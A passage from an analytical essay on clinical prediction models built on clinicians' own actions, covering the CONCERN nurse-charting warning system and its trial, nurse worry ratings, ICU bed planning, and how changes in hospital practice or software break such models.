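With all patient and process variables matched, the model was no better than chance (confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). Badgeley and colleagues conclude that it had mainly been predicting fractures from those variables, which it had inferred from the pixels. Matching on age and sex alone would not have revealed this.

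The researchers then used Naive Bayes to simulate a clinician who combines the image model's score with facts about the patient as if the two were independent. For comparison, they fitted a single model to the image and the patient facts together, which could learn how they overlapped. The patient facts alone had an AUROC of 0.79. Adding the image score as independent evidence raised it to 0.84, while the single model reached 0.86. When the simulated clinician also knew the process variables, the three figures were 0.87, 0.90 and 0.91.

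Overlooking the overlap therefore lowered the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.02, and the simulated clinician still did better with the score than without it. The harm may be greater than this suggests, because AUROC measures ranking and can fail to reflect estimates that are far too high or too low. A Naive Bayes model is also only a rough stand-in for a radiologist.

Badgeley and colleagues argue that the model's purpose matters. A fully autonomous system can benefit from patient and process variables, and they think it then doesn't matter whether anyone knows that it uses them. That assumes the hospital keeps handling patients the same way. But a radiologist who combines an image score with the patient's history and examination needs to know which of those facts the score already reflects. Otherwise, she can't tell how much new information the score adds.

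When the researchers repeated the matching on an Australian model by Gale and colleagues, its AUROC stayed at 0.99. This test was less strict because the Australian data had fewer variables to match on, but the result still leaves little doubt that a model can find fractures in the X-ray itself. The Australian model's developers had used twice as many training images, cropped each image to the hip joint and kept much more detail. The New York model had only 572 training images with fractures, which may be why it relied on indirect cues.

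### What a score might still add

A score based on a doctor's own actions gives her no new evidence about the patient, but it could work as a reminder. A doctor who was worried at 9 am may have seen 20 other patients by 3 pm, and a score that is still high could prompt her to go back. A list of her unresolved orders might work just as well, and she would be less likely to mistake it for a second opinion.

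A score can also combine many small actions. Suppose a nurse does five slightly unusual things during a shift, such as an extra pulse check and a comment beside a reading, and each multiplies the odds of deterioration by 1.5. None would be alarming alone, but if they are independent, together they multiply the odds by 7.6 and raise a 2% risk to 13%. The nurse remembers each action but may never have considered them together. If all five came from a single worry, however, the correct multiplier would be closer to 1.5, and a score that gave points for each action would itself double-count that worry. A model fitted to all five actions together could learn how they overlap.

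The third possible benefit is consistency. Clinicians may treat similar patients differently because they are tired or busy. A model trained on a doctor's past orders could estimate how often she tests patients like this one and prompt her when she departs from her usual practice. The bleeding study by Alur and colleagues makes this plausible, since a simple rule was more accurate overall than doctors who had additional information. But such a model needs data on the patient's condition, because it could not detect a forgotten order from today's orders alone.

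Research on sepsis alerts offers only indirect evidence about these benefits, partly because most studies ask how clinicians feel about alerts. Chen, a physician at Rush University Medical Center, summarises a 2015 study by Guidi and colleagues in which alerts led to clinical action but clinicians were sceptical and didn't see them as beneficial. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of health professionals' views, reports complaints about false alarms and low precision. It also found that staff valued predictions when an alert came with a specific intervention, or when the data were diffuse and the patient's course was hard to foresee. This last finding fits the idea that a score can help by adding up scattered signs.

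An alert can also change care even if the nurse who first reads it learns nothing new. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes an emergency department system that alerted nurses, who passed about 55% of the alerts on to physicians. Patients whose alerts were passed on were more likely to receive timely antibiotics. The alerts may have given nurses a reason to call about patients they were already worried about. The nurses may also have passed on alerts mainly for patients who looked sicker, in which case some would have received antibiotics promptly anyway.

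Clinicians' opinions are a weak test of whether an alert told them anything new, because a clinician may decide afterwards that she already knew, or credit the alert with something she had just read in the chart. Recording her estimate before she sees the score would be better.

Guo, Wu and colleagues provide a measure for data of this kind in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025). They fit one model that predicts the outcome from people's decisions alone, and another that predicts it from the decisions and the new signal together. They calculate how much better an ideal decision-maker would do with the second model. A hospital could ask nurses to rate each patient's risk before showing them the score, then use this method to check whether the score added information to their ratings. The ratings should be detailed, because if the hospital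 recorded only "worried" or "not worried", the score could appear to add information when it merely reflected how worried the nurse was.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether new information helps people in practice. They asked 421 people to guess house prices, first alone and then with a model's prediction. Participants saw six facts about each house, two of them disguised to be hard to interpret. One model used all six facts, with noise added to lower its accuracy, and the other used only the four that people could understand. The models had almost the same average error (14.3% and 14.5%).

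The model with the disguised facts reduced people's errors by 6.2 percentage points and the other model by 6.0, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. When the researchers highlighted the facts that gave the model information people lacked, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 points. The reported averages imply that, without the highlighting, the model with the disguised facts helped slightly less than the other (about 5.9 points against 6.3). New information therefore seems to have helped mainly when people could see where it was. Predicting house prices is very different from triage, but the experiment shows why a clinician might need to know which part of a score is new to her.

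### Showing two scores and flagging disagreement

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also suggest running a process model alongside a model trained directly on the patient's state and looking for patients on whom the two disagree. In their example, a patient has a CT scan of the lung arteries to look for a pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks blood flow in the lungs. A process model predicts low risk from what the physician does after the scan, while a model that analyses the scan predicts high risk. The physician may have mistaken an abnormality in a small artery for one in the airways, or the image model may be wrong. They argue that someone should investigate in either case.

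On a ward, the two scores could give four combinations.

| | Staff activity suggests high risk | Staff activity suggests low risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Measurements suggest high risk** | Staff are probably already responding | Staff may have missed something, or the model may be wrong |
| **Measurements suggest low risk** | Staff may have noticed something unrecorded, or the activity may reflect an old suspicion | Neither source gives a reason for concern |

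A clinician could learn something new from an alert about a patient in the top right cell. Alerting her only about these patients would also mean fewer alerts, though a smaller share of them would be correct. Suppose a patient-state model flags 100 patients, of whom 30 will deteriorate, and staff are already responding to 70 of the 100, including 27 of the 30 who will deteriorate. Alerting staff only about the 30 patients they are not responding to would cut the share of correct alerts from 30% to 10%, but would still cover all three deteriorating patients they had missed. A hospital that judged the system by positive predictive value alone would choose to send alerts about all 100 patients, which is less useful.

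The bottom left cell includes the patient whose worrying test came back normal. A single combined score might rate her as moderately ill. With two scores, the doctor could see that only the earlier activity suggests danger. Badgeley and colleagues recommend a similar approach for images, in which a model reports how much of its estimate comes from the image and how much from patient and process variables. A physician could then adjust for facts the model lacks, such as hormone therapy in a woman whose estimated fracture risk is higher because of menopause.

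Developers could also build a single score that focuses on what clinicians miss. Amin and colleagues recommend training AI systems to predict the part of the outcome that human information leaves unexplained. For triage, a developer could train a patient-state model on patients for whom nobody had yet placed a relevant order. Guo and colleagues found some support for this idea when they used chest X-rays to predict the results of heart-related blood tests. All five of their image models contained information that the radiologists' reports lacked, and vice versa.

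Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues did not test their proposal. The closest evidence comes from a hospital system that ran an image model for pulmonary embolism alongside its radiologists. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 of these scans, interpreted by 389 radiologists. The radiologists agreed with the model 97% of the time when it found no embolism and 84% of the time when it found one.

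Only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days. Where the radiologist had originally diagnosed an embolism and the model had not, both found none on 54% of the later scans. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or the clot may have dissolved with treatment. Where the radiologist had rejected the model's finding, the same disagreement did not recur on any later scan. Because so few patients were rescanned, and doctors presumably chose them for a reason, these figures can't show how often the radiologist or the model was right.

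Radiologists also disagreed with the model less over time, rejecting 30% of its positive findings in the first year but only 12% by the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say that the radiologists may have learned when to trust the model or simply begun to defer to it. Deference would undermine a system that flags disagreement, because a doctor who orders treatment in response to a high patient-state score also raises the process score. The two scores then agree even though only one reflects independent evidence. The hospital could keep them separate by having clinicians record their own assessment before they see the patient-state score.

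The patient-state model also has to be free of process information, and the hip-fracture study shows that this can be hard even with images. If the model picks up signs that staff aren't worried, it will give low scores to the same patients as the process model, and nobody will get an alert about the patients staff have missed. A developer could check for this by matching patients on staff activity, as Badgeley and colleagues did, and testing whether the patient-state model still predicts who will deteriorate.

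## Can one clinician's activity usefully inform colleagues and managers?

A nurse who has gone back four times to check a patient's pulse already knows she is worried, but the doctor covering the ward that night may not. He may be responsible for dozens of patients, and he probably hasn't read the comments she typed beside the readings. A score based on her checks could therefore give him new information. Double counting is mainly a risk for the person whose actions produced the score.

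### What nurses notice and who hears about it

The developers of CONCERN, led by Sarah Rossetti and Kenrick Cato, have made the fullest case for using clinicians' expertise as an input to a model. They start from the observation that nurses often notice a decline before the vital signs show it. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015) likewise reports that nurses often recognise deterioration through intuition rather than routine measurements. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of what a nurse might see. A patient may turn pale while needing slightly more oxygen, or his blood pressure may take longer to recover after she turns him in bed.

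A worried nurse checks on a patient more often and writes more down, but her colleagues may not notice. On a paper chart she could circle a value in red or put a coloured sheet at the front. Rossetti and colleagues argued in 2021 that electronic records have nothing that stands out in the same way, and that other staff rarely view the comments nurses enter.

A doctor who looks only at an oxygen saturation of 95% would think the patient was stable, but the nurse may have turned up the patient's oxygen three times to keep it there. Nurses told the CONCERN team that they typically use comments beside the saturation reading to point this out to the doctor.

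The developers of CONCERN accept that the nurse in this situation already knows her patient is at risk. CONCERN is meant to show her concern to the rest of the team.

### From charting to a colour

Among other charting events, CONCERN counts how often nurses took all five vital signs together and how often they took only one. The model also uses the time of day, the day of the week, the month and how long the patient has been in hospital. The developers interpret activity beyond what policy requires as a sign of concern, particularly at hours when such activity is unusual.

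The supplement to *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti and colleagues, 2025), the published report of the CONCERN trial, gives two examples of nurses' activity. In one, a nurse takes a patient's vital signs every two hours on a unit that requires them every six. In the other, a nurse withholds a scheduled dose of metoprolol, which slows the heart, because the patient's pulse, usually about 90, is about 60. A pulse of 60 is normal for most people, so a score with fixed limits would not flag it.

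In the trial, the software recalculated each patient's risk every hour from the previous 24 hours of data. It displayed a green, yellow or red icon for each patient in the patient list, which nurses, doctors and other prescribers see when they log in. Double-clicking the icon opened a screen with the factors behind the score and its trend over up to three days. A doctor could therefore see that extra vital-sign checks had raised the score and look up those checks in the chart.

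The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021), uses red for patients who are already showing signs of deterioration and yellow for patients at increased risk who aren't yet showing such signs. The developers set the model to mark 2% or 3% of patients red. They expected yellow to help most, because staff probably already know about the red patients.

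Before the trial, the team used simulated cases to show a prototype to 17 nurses and 6 physicians. Several said it matched how they work. Some pointed out that nurses often enter observations in a batch later in the shift, so a nurse's concern might reach the model late. Others worried that the tool would reduce the time staff spend with patients.

### Comparing CONCERN with vital-sign scores

In 2021, Rossetti and colleagues compared CONCERN with the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) and the National Early Warning Score (NEWS). They divided each score into low, moderate and high risk, and tested how well these levels predicted deterioration as defined for CONCERN. With CONCERN alone, patients at high risk had 13.32 times the hazard of those at low risk.

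The researchers then put all three scores into one model, so each score's hazard ratio compares patients with the same levels on the other two.

| Score | Moderate against low risk | High against low risk |
|---|---|---|
| CONCERN | 1.88 | 6.69 |
| MEWS | 1.08 | 1.74 |
| NEWS | 1.09 | 1.59 |

The hazard ratio of 6.69 is good evidence that CONCERN's inputs carry predictive information that the two vital-sign scores don't fully capture. But the table makes the vital-sign scores look weaker than they are. MEWS and NEWS use many of the same measurements, so when both are in one model, the effect of those measurements is split between them. A patient who is high on both has about 2.8 times (1.74 × 1.59) the hazard of a patient who is low on both, which is a fairer figure to compare with 6.69.

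Three other features of the comparison favour CONCERN. Its developers designed the top level, red, to be rare, and a score that gives its top level to very few patients will usually have a higher hazard ratio at that level. The outcome also includes rapid response calls and transfers, which a worried nurse can help bring about. The joint model uses only three levels of each vital-sign score, so some of CONCERN's apparent advantage may come from trends in the measurements that those levels leave out.

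### What the 42-hour lead means

The best-known claim about CONCERN is that it detects deterioration 42 hours earlier than other scores. The figure comes from the 2021 evaluation, which compared likelihood ratios at different times before an event. For a score level x and a time h hours ahead, the ratio is

L(x, h) = P(x | event in h hours) / P(x | no event in h hours)

A red CONCERN score 48 hours before an event had about the same ratio as a high MEWS or NEWS score 6 hours before one.

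This compares how strongly each score pointed to an event. The researchers did not follow individual patients and find that CONCERN turned red 42 hours before MEWS rose. The invented figures below show how much such a comparison can differ from the lead time in individual patients.

| | High score among patients with an event ahead | High score among other patients | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
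| CONCERN, 48 hours before | 4% | 0.5% | 8 |
| Vital-sign score, 6 hours before | 40% | 5% | 8 |

Here CONCERN's lead would be 42 hours by the published method, even though only 1 in 25 of the patients who went on to deteriorate would have had a red score 48 hours before the event.

Later papers by the same team use looser wording. The protocol describes CONCERN as able to detect deterioration 42 hours earlier than MEWS, and the 2024 preprint describes the 42 hours as lead time for the care team. To measure time gained at the bedside, researchers would need to set the scores to produce the same number of false alarms, then record when each first flagged the same patient. They would also need to know when the care team first acted, since an early flag saves no time if the doctor is already treating the patient.

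### The randomised trial

The trial is much stronger evidence than the 2021 evaluation, because it tested whether showing the score to staff helped patients. A computer randomly assigned 74 units at four hospitals in two health systems in the northeastern United States, half to display the CONCERN score and half to continue usual care without it. Each system ran the trial for a year, one from October 2020 and the other from October 2021. Both groups kept their existing policies for responding to patients who were getting worse.

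The main analysis covered 60,893 adult hospital stays. It excluded patients in palliative care and those who had a do-not-resuscitate order before any of the events the trial counted. Rossetti and colleagues report the following results, counting an event only if it was the patient's first.

| Outcome | Units with CONCERN | Usual care | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 181 | 265 | 0.644 (0.532 to 0.778) |
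| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.925 (0.861 to 0.993) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.249 (1.093 to 1.426) |

The CONCERN group had 33,024 stays and the usual-care group had 27,869. The trial found no clear difference in cardiac arrests or readmissions. Stays were shorter with CONCERN, but the size of the reduction is uncertain. The researchers report 11.2%, but their adjusted ratio of 0.914 implies 8.6%, as do their estimated average stays of 157.9 hours with CONCERN and 172.7 hours with usual care.

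NEJM Journal Watch reports death rates of 0.55% in the CONCERN group and 0.95% in the usual-care group, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. These rates are unadjusted, and the usual-care group had 12 intensive care units while the CONCERN group had 9. The adjusted analysis accounts for whether a patient was in intensive care. Applying its hazard ratio to the usual-care death rate gives one fewer death for roughly every 300 patients, which would still be a large benefit from displaying a coloured icon.

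### Reasons for caution about the deaths

The increase in transfers may explain how CONCERN saved lives. If a doctor sees a yellow icon, examines the patient and moves him to intensive care a day sooner, the patient may survive an illness that would have killed him on the ward. The researchers favour this explanation and cite earlier studies in which delayed transfers were associated with higher mortality.

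But the way the preprint counts deaths allows another explanation. The analysis followed each patient only until the first event, so a patient who had an unplanned transfer and died in intensive care a week later would count as a transfer and not as a death. An intervention that increased transfers could therefore reduce the number of deaths in the table without saving anyone.

A rough calculation shows that this could matter. Going by the hazard ratios, the CONCERN group had about 100 fewer deaths and about 100 more transfers than it would have had under usual care. If all the extra transfers were patients who would otherwise have died on the ward, and all of them died in intensive care, there would be no reduction in deaths. That assumption is extreme, because many patients survive intensive care. Sepsis also fell, which left more patients whose deaths could be counted and would tend to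 make the reduction look smaller than it was. A comparison of all deaths in hospital, including those after a transfer or sepsis, would show how much of the reduction was real.

The exclusion of patients with do-not-resuscitate orders could have had a similar effect. A red score might prompt a doctor to discuss such an order with a very sick patient. If the patient agreed and then died, he would be excluded from the CONCERN group, while a similar patient on a usual-care unit might stay in the analysis and count as a death. How often this happened would depend on how often the score changed the timing of those discussions.

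Patients also moved between units, and the researchers assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. A patient could therefore benefit from an early warning on one unit and have a later event assigned to another. The trial was open label, according to Veeva's copy of its registration, so staff knew which units had the score. Doctors who worked on both kinds of unit could have carried habits from one to the other, which would tend to make CONCERN look less effective than it was.

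Even with these limitations, random assignment makes the trial more convincing than the before-and-after studies of sepsis alerts, and the reduction in the hazard of death could be much smaller than the reported 36% and still matter. But the size of the benefit is less certain than the narrow interval suggests.

### Which part of CONCERN helped?

Even if the whole benefit was real, the trial can't show that process features caused it. Units with CONCERN received a score, a new display and an organised introduction to both. The protocol planned training sessions of about 30 minutes, posters, pocket cards and local "champions" to support colleagues. Staff who had just been reminded to watch for deterioration might have watched more carefully with any reasonable score.

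The score also uses the content of nursing notes, and the 2021 version used demographic details and the patient's location in the hospital as well. Some of the score's predictive power may come from these inputs and not from the timing or frequency of charting.

To isolate the contribution of process features, a trial would need a third group of units with the same icon, training and champions but a score based only on vital signs. If those units did as well as the CONCERN units, the display and training would probably explain most of the benefit. This comparison matters more to a developer choosing inputs than to a hospital deciding whether to adopt the complete package.

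*Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* comes closer to separating the inputs. Two members of the CONCERN team, Cato and Rossetti, worked on the study, which used records of 63,285 intensive care patients from a database covering 208 American hospitals. The models predicted death or cardiac arrest using data from 36 to 12 hours before that event or before the patient's discharge.

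| Inputs | Share of deteriorating patients flagged | Positive predictive value | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEWS | 24% | 12% | 0.67 |
| Charting counts | 23% | 19% | 0.67 |
| Both | 28% | 26% | 0.71 |

With both charting and vital signs as input, there were about three false alarms for every correct one, compared with about seven for MEWS. This supports the idea that charting adds information to vital signs, and suggests that developers should use both, though the CONCERN team has presented its reliance on charting instead of physiological values as a strength.

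The study probably overstates the gain. The researchers applied MEWS with its standard points and a fixed threshold but fitted the combined model to the data, so some of the improvement could come from weighting the vital signs better. Fitting a model with only the vital signs would have shown how much.

The time window creates another problem, similar to the one in the sepsis evaluations. For patients who survived, the data came from the day and a half before they left, when most were recovering and nurses had less reason to check them. In real use, a model also has to score patients in the middle of their stay, and their charting may look much more like that of patients who later die.

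In these intensive care records, patients who deteriorated had an average of 37.5 heart-rate entries, compared with 24.7 for the others, but both groups had an average of 1.3 notes. CONCERN also counts notes, so it would be worth checking how much the note count adds to its predictions on an ordinary ward.

The study also cites earlier work by some of the same researchers, in which charting models performed well when trained on data from many American hospitals. This is useful evidence that the pattern extends beyond the two health systems in the trial. But it concerns prediction, and replicating the effect on deaths would require another trial, preferably run by people who did not develop the system.

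### Asking nurses directly

A hospital that wants to know whether nurses are worried could ask them. Many hospitals already let nurses call for urgent help because they are worried, even if the patient's vital signs are normal. Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025) note in *When Nurses Worry* that early warning tools often include nurse worry, but that its meaning is not always clear. A rating scale makes that meaning more definite.

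Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues tested such a scale on four units at the Mayo Clinic (*The fifth vital sign?*, 2019). At the start of each shift, nurses gave every patient a Worry Factor from 0 to 4, and updated it if their view changed. A rating of 2 or more meant the nurse believed the patient was deteriorating. The study covered 31,159 patient-shifts, and nurses returned 93% of the expected forms.

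The ratings strongly predicted transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, with a likelihood ratio of 17.8 for a Worry Factor of 3 or 4 and 40.4 for a 4 alone. But transfers were so rare, at 0.15% per patient-day, that even a rating of 4 raised the risk to only 5.8%. Reviewers who did not know the ratings examined 492 cases that nurses had identified as possible deterioration and confirmed 77% of them. They confirmed 68% of the cases from nurses with less than a year of experience and 79% of those from other nurses, which is consistent with the ratings drawing on expertise.

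The nurses' ratings predicted transfers with an AUROC of at least 0.92, higher than that of most published early warning scores. But the comparison favors the ratings, because a worried nurse calls a doctor, who may then arrange the transfer. The ratings therefore partly predict the result of the nurses' own actions. The reviews also mostly covered patients whom nurses had flagged, so they give little information about how many deteriorating patients the nurses missed.

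When a nurse's worry increased, Romero-Brufau and colleagues recorded how often the nurse then contacted the provider (a doctor, nurse practitioner or physician assistant) and how often the provider came to the bedside. This may be the most useful result for judging CONCERN.

| New Worry Factor | Nurse contacted the provider | Provider came to the bedside |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93% | 29% |
| 3 | 97% | 38% |
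| 4 | 98% | 43% |

In almost every case, the nurse had already told the provider. A red score at that point would have added little to the phone call. If other hospitals are similar, doctors can use a charting score mainly to learn about milder concerns, before the nurse feels able to justify a call. The CONCERN team also expected yellow scores to be the most useful.

The low rate of bedside visits suggests that providers may be failing to respond, as well as lacking information, although some will have dealt with the patient by phone and a rapid response team may have seen other patients. A red icon could persuade a doctor who sometimes discounts a nurse's worry, even though it adds nothing to what the nurse has said. But the doctor might mistake the icon for independent confirmation and so count the nurse's judgement twice.

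The Dutch-Early-Nurse-Worry-Indicator-Score is more structured and asks nurses about particular changes, such as changes in a patient's behaviour. Romero-Brufau and colleagues report that the score improved on calling criteria based on vital signs in a study that did not include patients on medical wards. *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring*, a study of patients on surgical wards, found that a nurse worry checklist could help identify those who had complications. Nurses often gave a patient's report of feeling worse as a reason for their worry, and a count of pulse checks would not include that report.

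Direct ratings are easier to interpret than scores inferred from charting. A colleague who sees a Worry Factor of 3 knows that a particular nurse thinks the patient is deteriorating, and can ask her why. With a yellow CONCERN score, the colleague has to work out whether the extra charting reflected concern, a new unit policy or a student practising. A direct rating also remains meaningful if the hospital changes how often nurses must record vital signs.

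The disadvantage is that rating patients adds to nurses' work. With three shifts a day, the 100 beds in the Mayo study could require up to 300 ratings daily, which would take 100 minutes of nursing time if each took 20 seconds. Rossetti and colleagues criticise both worry scores for adding to nurses' paperwork, whereas CONCERN uses entries that nurses make anyway. Nurses may also stop thinking carefully about a rating they have to enter for every patient, when most patients are fine.

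A hospital could reduce the work of collecting ratings by using charting to decide when to ask nurses for one. If a nurse had checked a patient more often than usual, the record system could prompt her for a rating and a reason, and her colleagues would then see her stated judgement. The hospital would need perhaps a tenth as many ratings. This prompt alone would miss patients whom nobody was watching closely, so the system should also prompt for a rating when a patient's vital signs are abnormal.

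Neither approach works when staff have no concern to record. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* studied the messages that hospital staff send each other about patients. Of 5,114 hospital stays in which a patient deteriorated, 28% had no message in the 12 hours before the event and 13% had none in the 24 hours before it. Some of those patients may have declined suddenly, and staff may have talked about others in person. For the rest, a model based on messages would have had no recent sign of concern to use.

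### Planning beds and staff

Managers have a different use for these scores. A bed manager deciding how many intensive care beds to keep free tonight needs to know how many patients doctors will transfer. She doesn't need to find patients they have overlooked. If the doctors' suspicions lead to transfers, a score that only reflects those suspicions still meets her need.

*Development of a dynamic prediction model for unplanned ICU admission and mortality*, which used data from more than 2.2 million hospital admissions, suggests that its model's predictions could help a hospital estimate how many patients will leave a department because they die or move to intensive care.

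The expected number of transfers is the sum of the patients' individual risks. Suppose a hospital has 400 ward patients with the following risks of transfer in the next 24 hours.

| Score | Patients | Risk for each patient | Expected transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 10 | 15% | 1.5 |
| Yellow | 60 | 3% | 1.8 |
| Green | 330 | 0.3% | 1.0 |
| Total | 400 | | 4.3 |

If the risks are accurate and the patients' transfers are independent, there will be two to six transfers on about four days in five. The manager can plan for that range without knowing which patients will move. An error about one patient matters little if opposite errors about others cancel it.

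Developers should test such a model differently from a bedside warning, by checking whether its predicted totals match the actual totals on busy and quiet days. The AUROC is less important because it measures only ranking. It also doesn't matter whether a doctor had already suspected each patient's illness. But the inputs must exist when the manager makes her decision, so an order placed at midnight can't help set the staffing for a shift that began at 7 pm.

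Double counting can return if the manager has other sources. Charge nurses may phone her every afternoon with the number of patients they are worried about. If she adds those patients to the model's total, she will count much of the nurses' concern twice and keep too many beds empty.

Forecasting how many nurses a ward needs is harder. Suppose two wards have equally sick patients, but one is short of nurses. Its nurses only have time to chart every four hours, while nurses on the other ward chart every two. A model that measured workload by the number of entries would recommend more nurses for the ward that already has enough. The model would correctly estimate how much work each ward does, but the manager wants to know how much work each ward's patients need. Measurements of the patients' condition, or the charge nurses' estimates of what they can't get done, would be more useful to her.

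CONCERN's protocol includes a dashboard that shows nursing directors the patients' scores in each unit. This could help them send an experienced nurse to a unit with several patients scored yellow. Using the same charting data to judge individual nurses would be less wise, because they might then chart to satisfy their managers, which would weaken the signal.

Managers would also have to plan for the effects of using the score. In a review of the trial for JournalFeed, Liu was enthusiastic about CONCERN but advised hospitals to increase their intensive care capacity before adopting it. At the trial's usual-care rate, a hospital with 30,000 similar admissions a year would have about 400 unplanned transfers to intensive care. The 25% increase seen in the trial would add about 100, or two a week. If the intensive care unit were already full, some of those patients would have to wait on the ward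 or take a bed that another patient needed.

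## Will the link survive changes in how staff work?

A bed manager who forecasts tonight's transfers from today's charting assumes that staff still chart as they did in the records used to train her model. These habits often change when a hospital rewrites a protocol, loses nurses or replaces software. The forecasts can then be wrong even if the patients are no different.

### From illness to the record

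A patient's illness shapes what a clinician believes, and that belief leads to an action such as an order or an extra pulse check. Other things affect the action too. A sepsis protocol may require a lactate test that the doctor would not have chosen. A nurse with nine patients may skip a check she thinks is worthwhile. Billing rules can reward longer notes, and an order form with a box already ticked produces orders that nobody thought about.

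Let S be the severity of the illness, A the recorded action, Y the outcome and W the working conditions, meaning policy, workload, billing and software. Suppose, for simplicity, that A and W don't themselves affect the outcome. Then

P(Y | A, W) = Σₛ P(Y | S = s) × P(S = s | A, W)

The first term on the right is how dangerous each level of severity is. The second is how sick the patients with that action tend to be, which depends on working conditions because they affect who gets the action. A model fitted to past records estimates P(Y | A, W) for the conditions of that time. A feature has *causal stability* if its relation to the outcome stays the same when policies, staffing or software change.

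A feature can have a stable link to an outcome without causing it. A high troponin level doesn't cause a heart attack, because the troponin comes from heart muscle that is already damaged. Doctors can still rely on the level because hospital policy doesn't affect how damaged muscle releases troponin. A troponin order is a less stable signal because a policy change can alter which patients get the test.

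### When everyone gets a troponin test

In the invented chest-pain example, doctors chose whom to test. Suppose the hospital now requires the test for everyone with chest pain but keeps the old model, which still assigns a 33% risk to patients with a test order. The middle column below shows a milder rule that tests most patients.

| | Doctors choose | Most patients tested | Everyone tested |
|---|---|---|---|
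| Orders among 100 patients with heart attacks | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| Orders among 900 other patients | 180 | 540 | 900 |
| Likelihood ratio of an order | 4.5 | 1.6 | 1 |
| True risk for a patient with an order | 33% | 15% | 10% |
| Heart attacks the old model expects | 100 | 218 | 333 |
| AUROC of the old model | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Under the universal rule, the old model scores all 1,000 patients at 33% and so predicts 333 heart attacks, when the actual number is 100. At the hospital entrance, where nobody had an order yet, the same model predicted 14. The patients and the model's weights did not change in either case.

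*The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes* gives a similar example of a sepsis model that learns from lactate orders and performs worse when a new policy requires more frequent testing. Like the troponin table, this is an illustration, not a measurement.

The new rule also affects models that use only test results. When doctors chose whom to test, a normal troponin lowered a tested patient's risk from 33% to 2.4%. If the test works equally well in the newly tested patients, a normal result under the universal rule lowers the risk from 10% to about 0.6%. A model fitted only to patients whom doctors had chosen to test would estimate the risk after a normal result at about four times its true value. Removing the test order from the model's inputs would not fix this, because the doctors' choices also determined which patients had results.

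### Building a model to withstand a shift

The general problem is dataset shift, which *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* (2025) defines as a difference between training and test data in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. The paper lists changed clinical protocols as one cause. Patients can also change, for example when a hospital starts admitting older people.

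In *I-SPEC*, Subbaswamy and Saria (2020) propose that developers decide in advance which changes a model should withstand. An algorithm first uses pooled records from several hospitals to infer a partial causal graph, a diagram of which variables may influence each other or share a hidden cause. The hospital is one of the variables, so the graph suggests which inputs arise differently from site to site. The developer chooses which of these differences to protect against, and the algorithm then searches for the most accurate prediction that would stay valid if the chosen inputs arose differently.

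This differs from automatically keeping every relation that holds across the training hospitals. If those hospitals all follow the same testing protocol, a relation that depends on the protocol will look stable. Subbaswamy and Saria argue that the developer then won't know the model is vulnerable until a hospital with a different protocol uses it.

Their predictions use the causal notation *do*. P(heart attack | order) is the risk among patients whom a doctor chose to test, which is 33% in the example. P(heart attack | do(order)) is the risk if an outside rule ordered the test for everyone, which is 10%. The second figure doesn't depend on how doctors choose whom to test.

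A model can sometimes use an unstable input this way without treating it as evidence of illness. Suppose the hour of a blood draw and an illness both affect a hormone level, and sicker patients tend to have their blood drawn at night. In this simple case,

P(ill | level, do(hour)) ∝ P(ill) × P(level | ill, hour)

This model starts from the overall probability of illness, P(ill), and uses the hour of the draw only to interpret the measured level. An ordinary model would start from P(ill | hour), the probability of illness given the hour, so a 4 am draw would itself raise the estimated risk.

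Subbaswamy and Saria tested their method by predicting death from the first day's data for 24,787 intensive care patients at three hospitals. They used 17 real inputs, such as age and worst heart rate, and simulated another: whether staff took laboratory measurements in the morning or at night. In the simulation, death was associated with morning measurements at the first hospital and night measurements at the third, and was unrelated to timing at the second. They trained the models on data from the first hospital only, but used data from all three to build the graph.

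| Model | Inputs used | AUROC at hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores shifts | 18 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Protects against every shift detected | 7 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Protects against shifts in measurement time and admission type | 13 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Protecting against the two chosen shifts lowered AUROC by 0.05 at the first hospital and raised it by 0.01 and 0.02 at the others. Protecting against all shifts gave a lower AUROC at every site. In the inferred graph, ten variables were linked to death, but only age was a direct cause. Bicarbonate, a blood measurement, was linked to death through hidden common causes, such as a kidney condition. The researchers chose not to protect against changes in bicarbonate because those changes might reflect real differences in patients' illness or treatment.

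Neither protected model used measurement time or admission type, so in this case the method was in effect a careful way of choosing which inputs to drop. The fall from 0.88 to 0.80 also doesn't show how much real ordering habits differ, because the researchers designed the reversal. In a separate simulation, the ordinary model had smaller errors than the protected ones when shifts were small, but much larger errors when shifts were big. So a hospital that expects its practices to stay much the same may reasonably keep an unstable feature.

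### Measured losses of accuracy

One of the largest measured losses in predictive performance followed a change of software. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019), Nestor, McDermott and colleagues used data from the first day of 21,877 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012 to predict deaths. For each of 181 measurements, the models received the value, whether staff had taken it in a given hour and the time since they had last taken it. In 2008, the hospital replaced its record system, and the code for heart rate changed from 211 to 220045. A model built to read only the old code would treat every later patient as though staff had never measured their heart rate.

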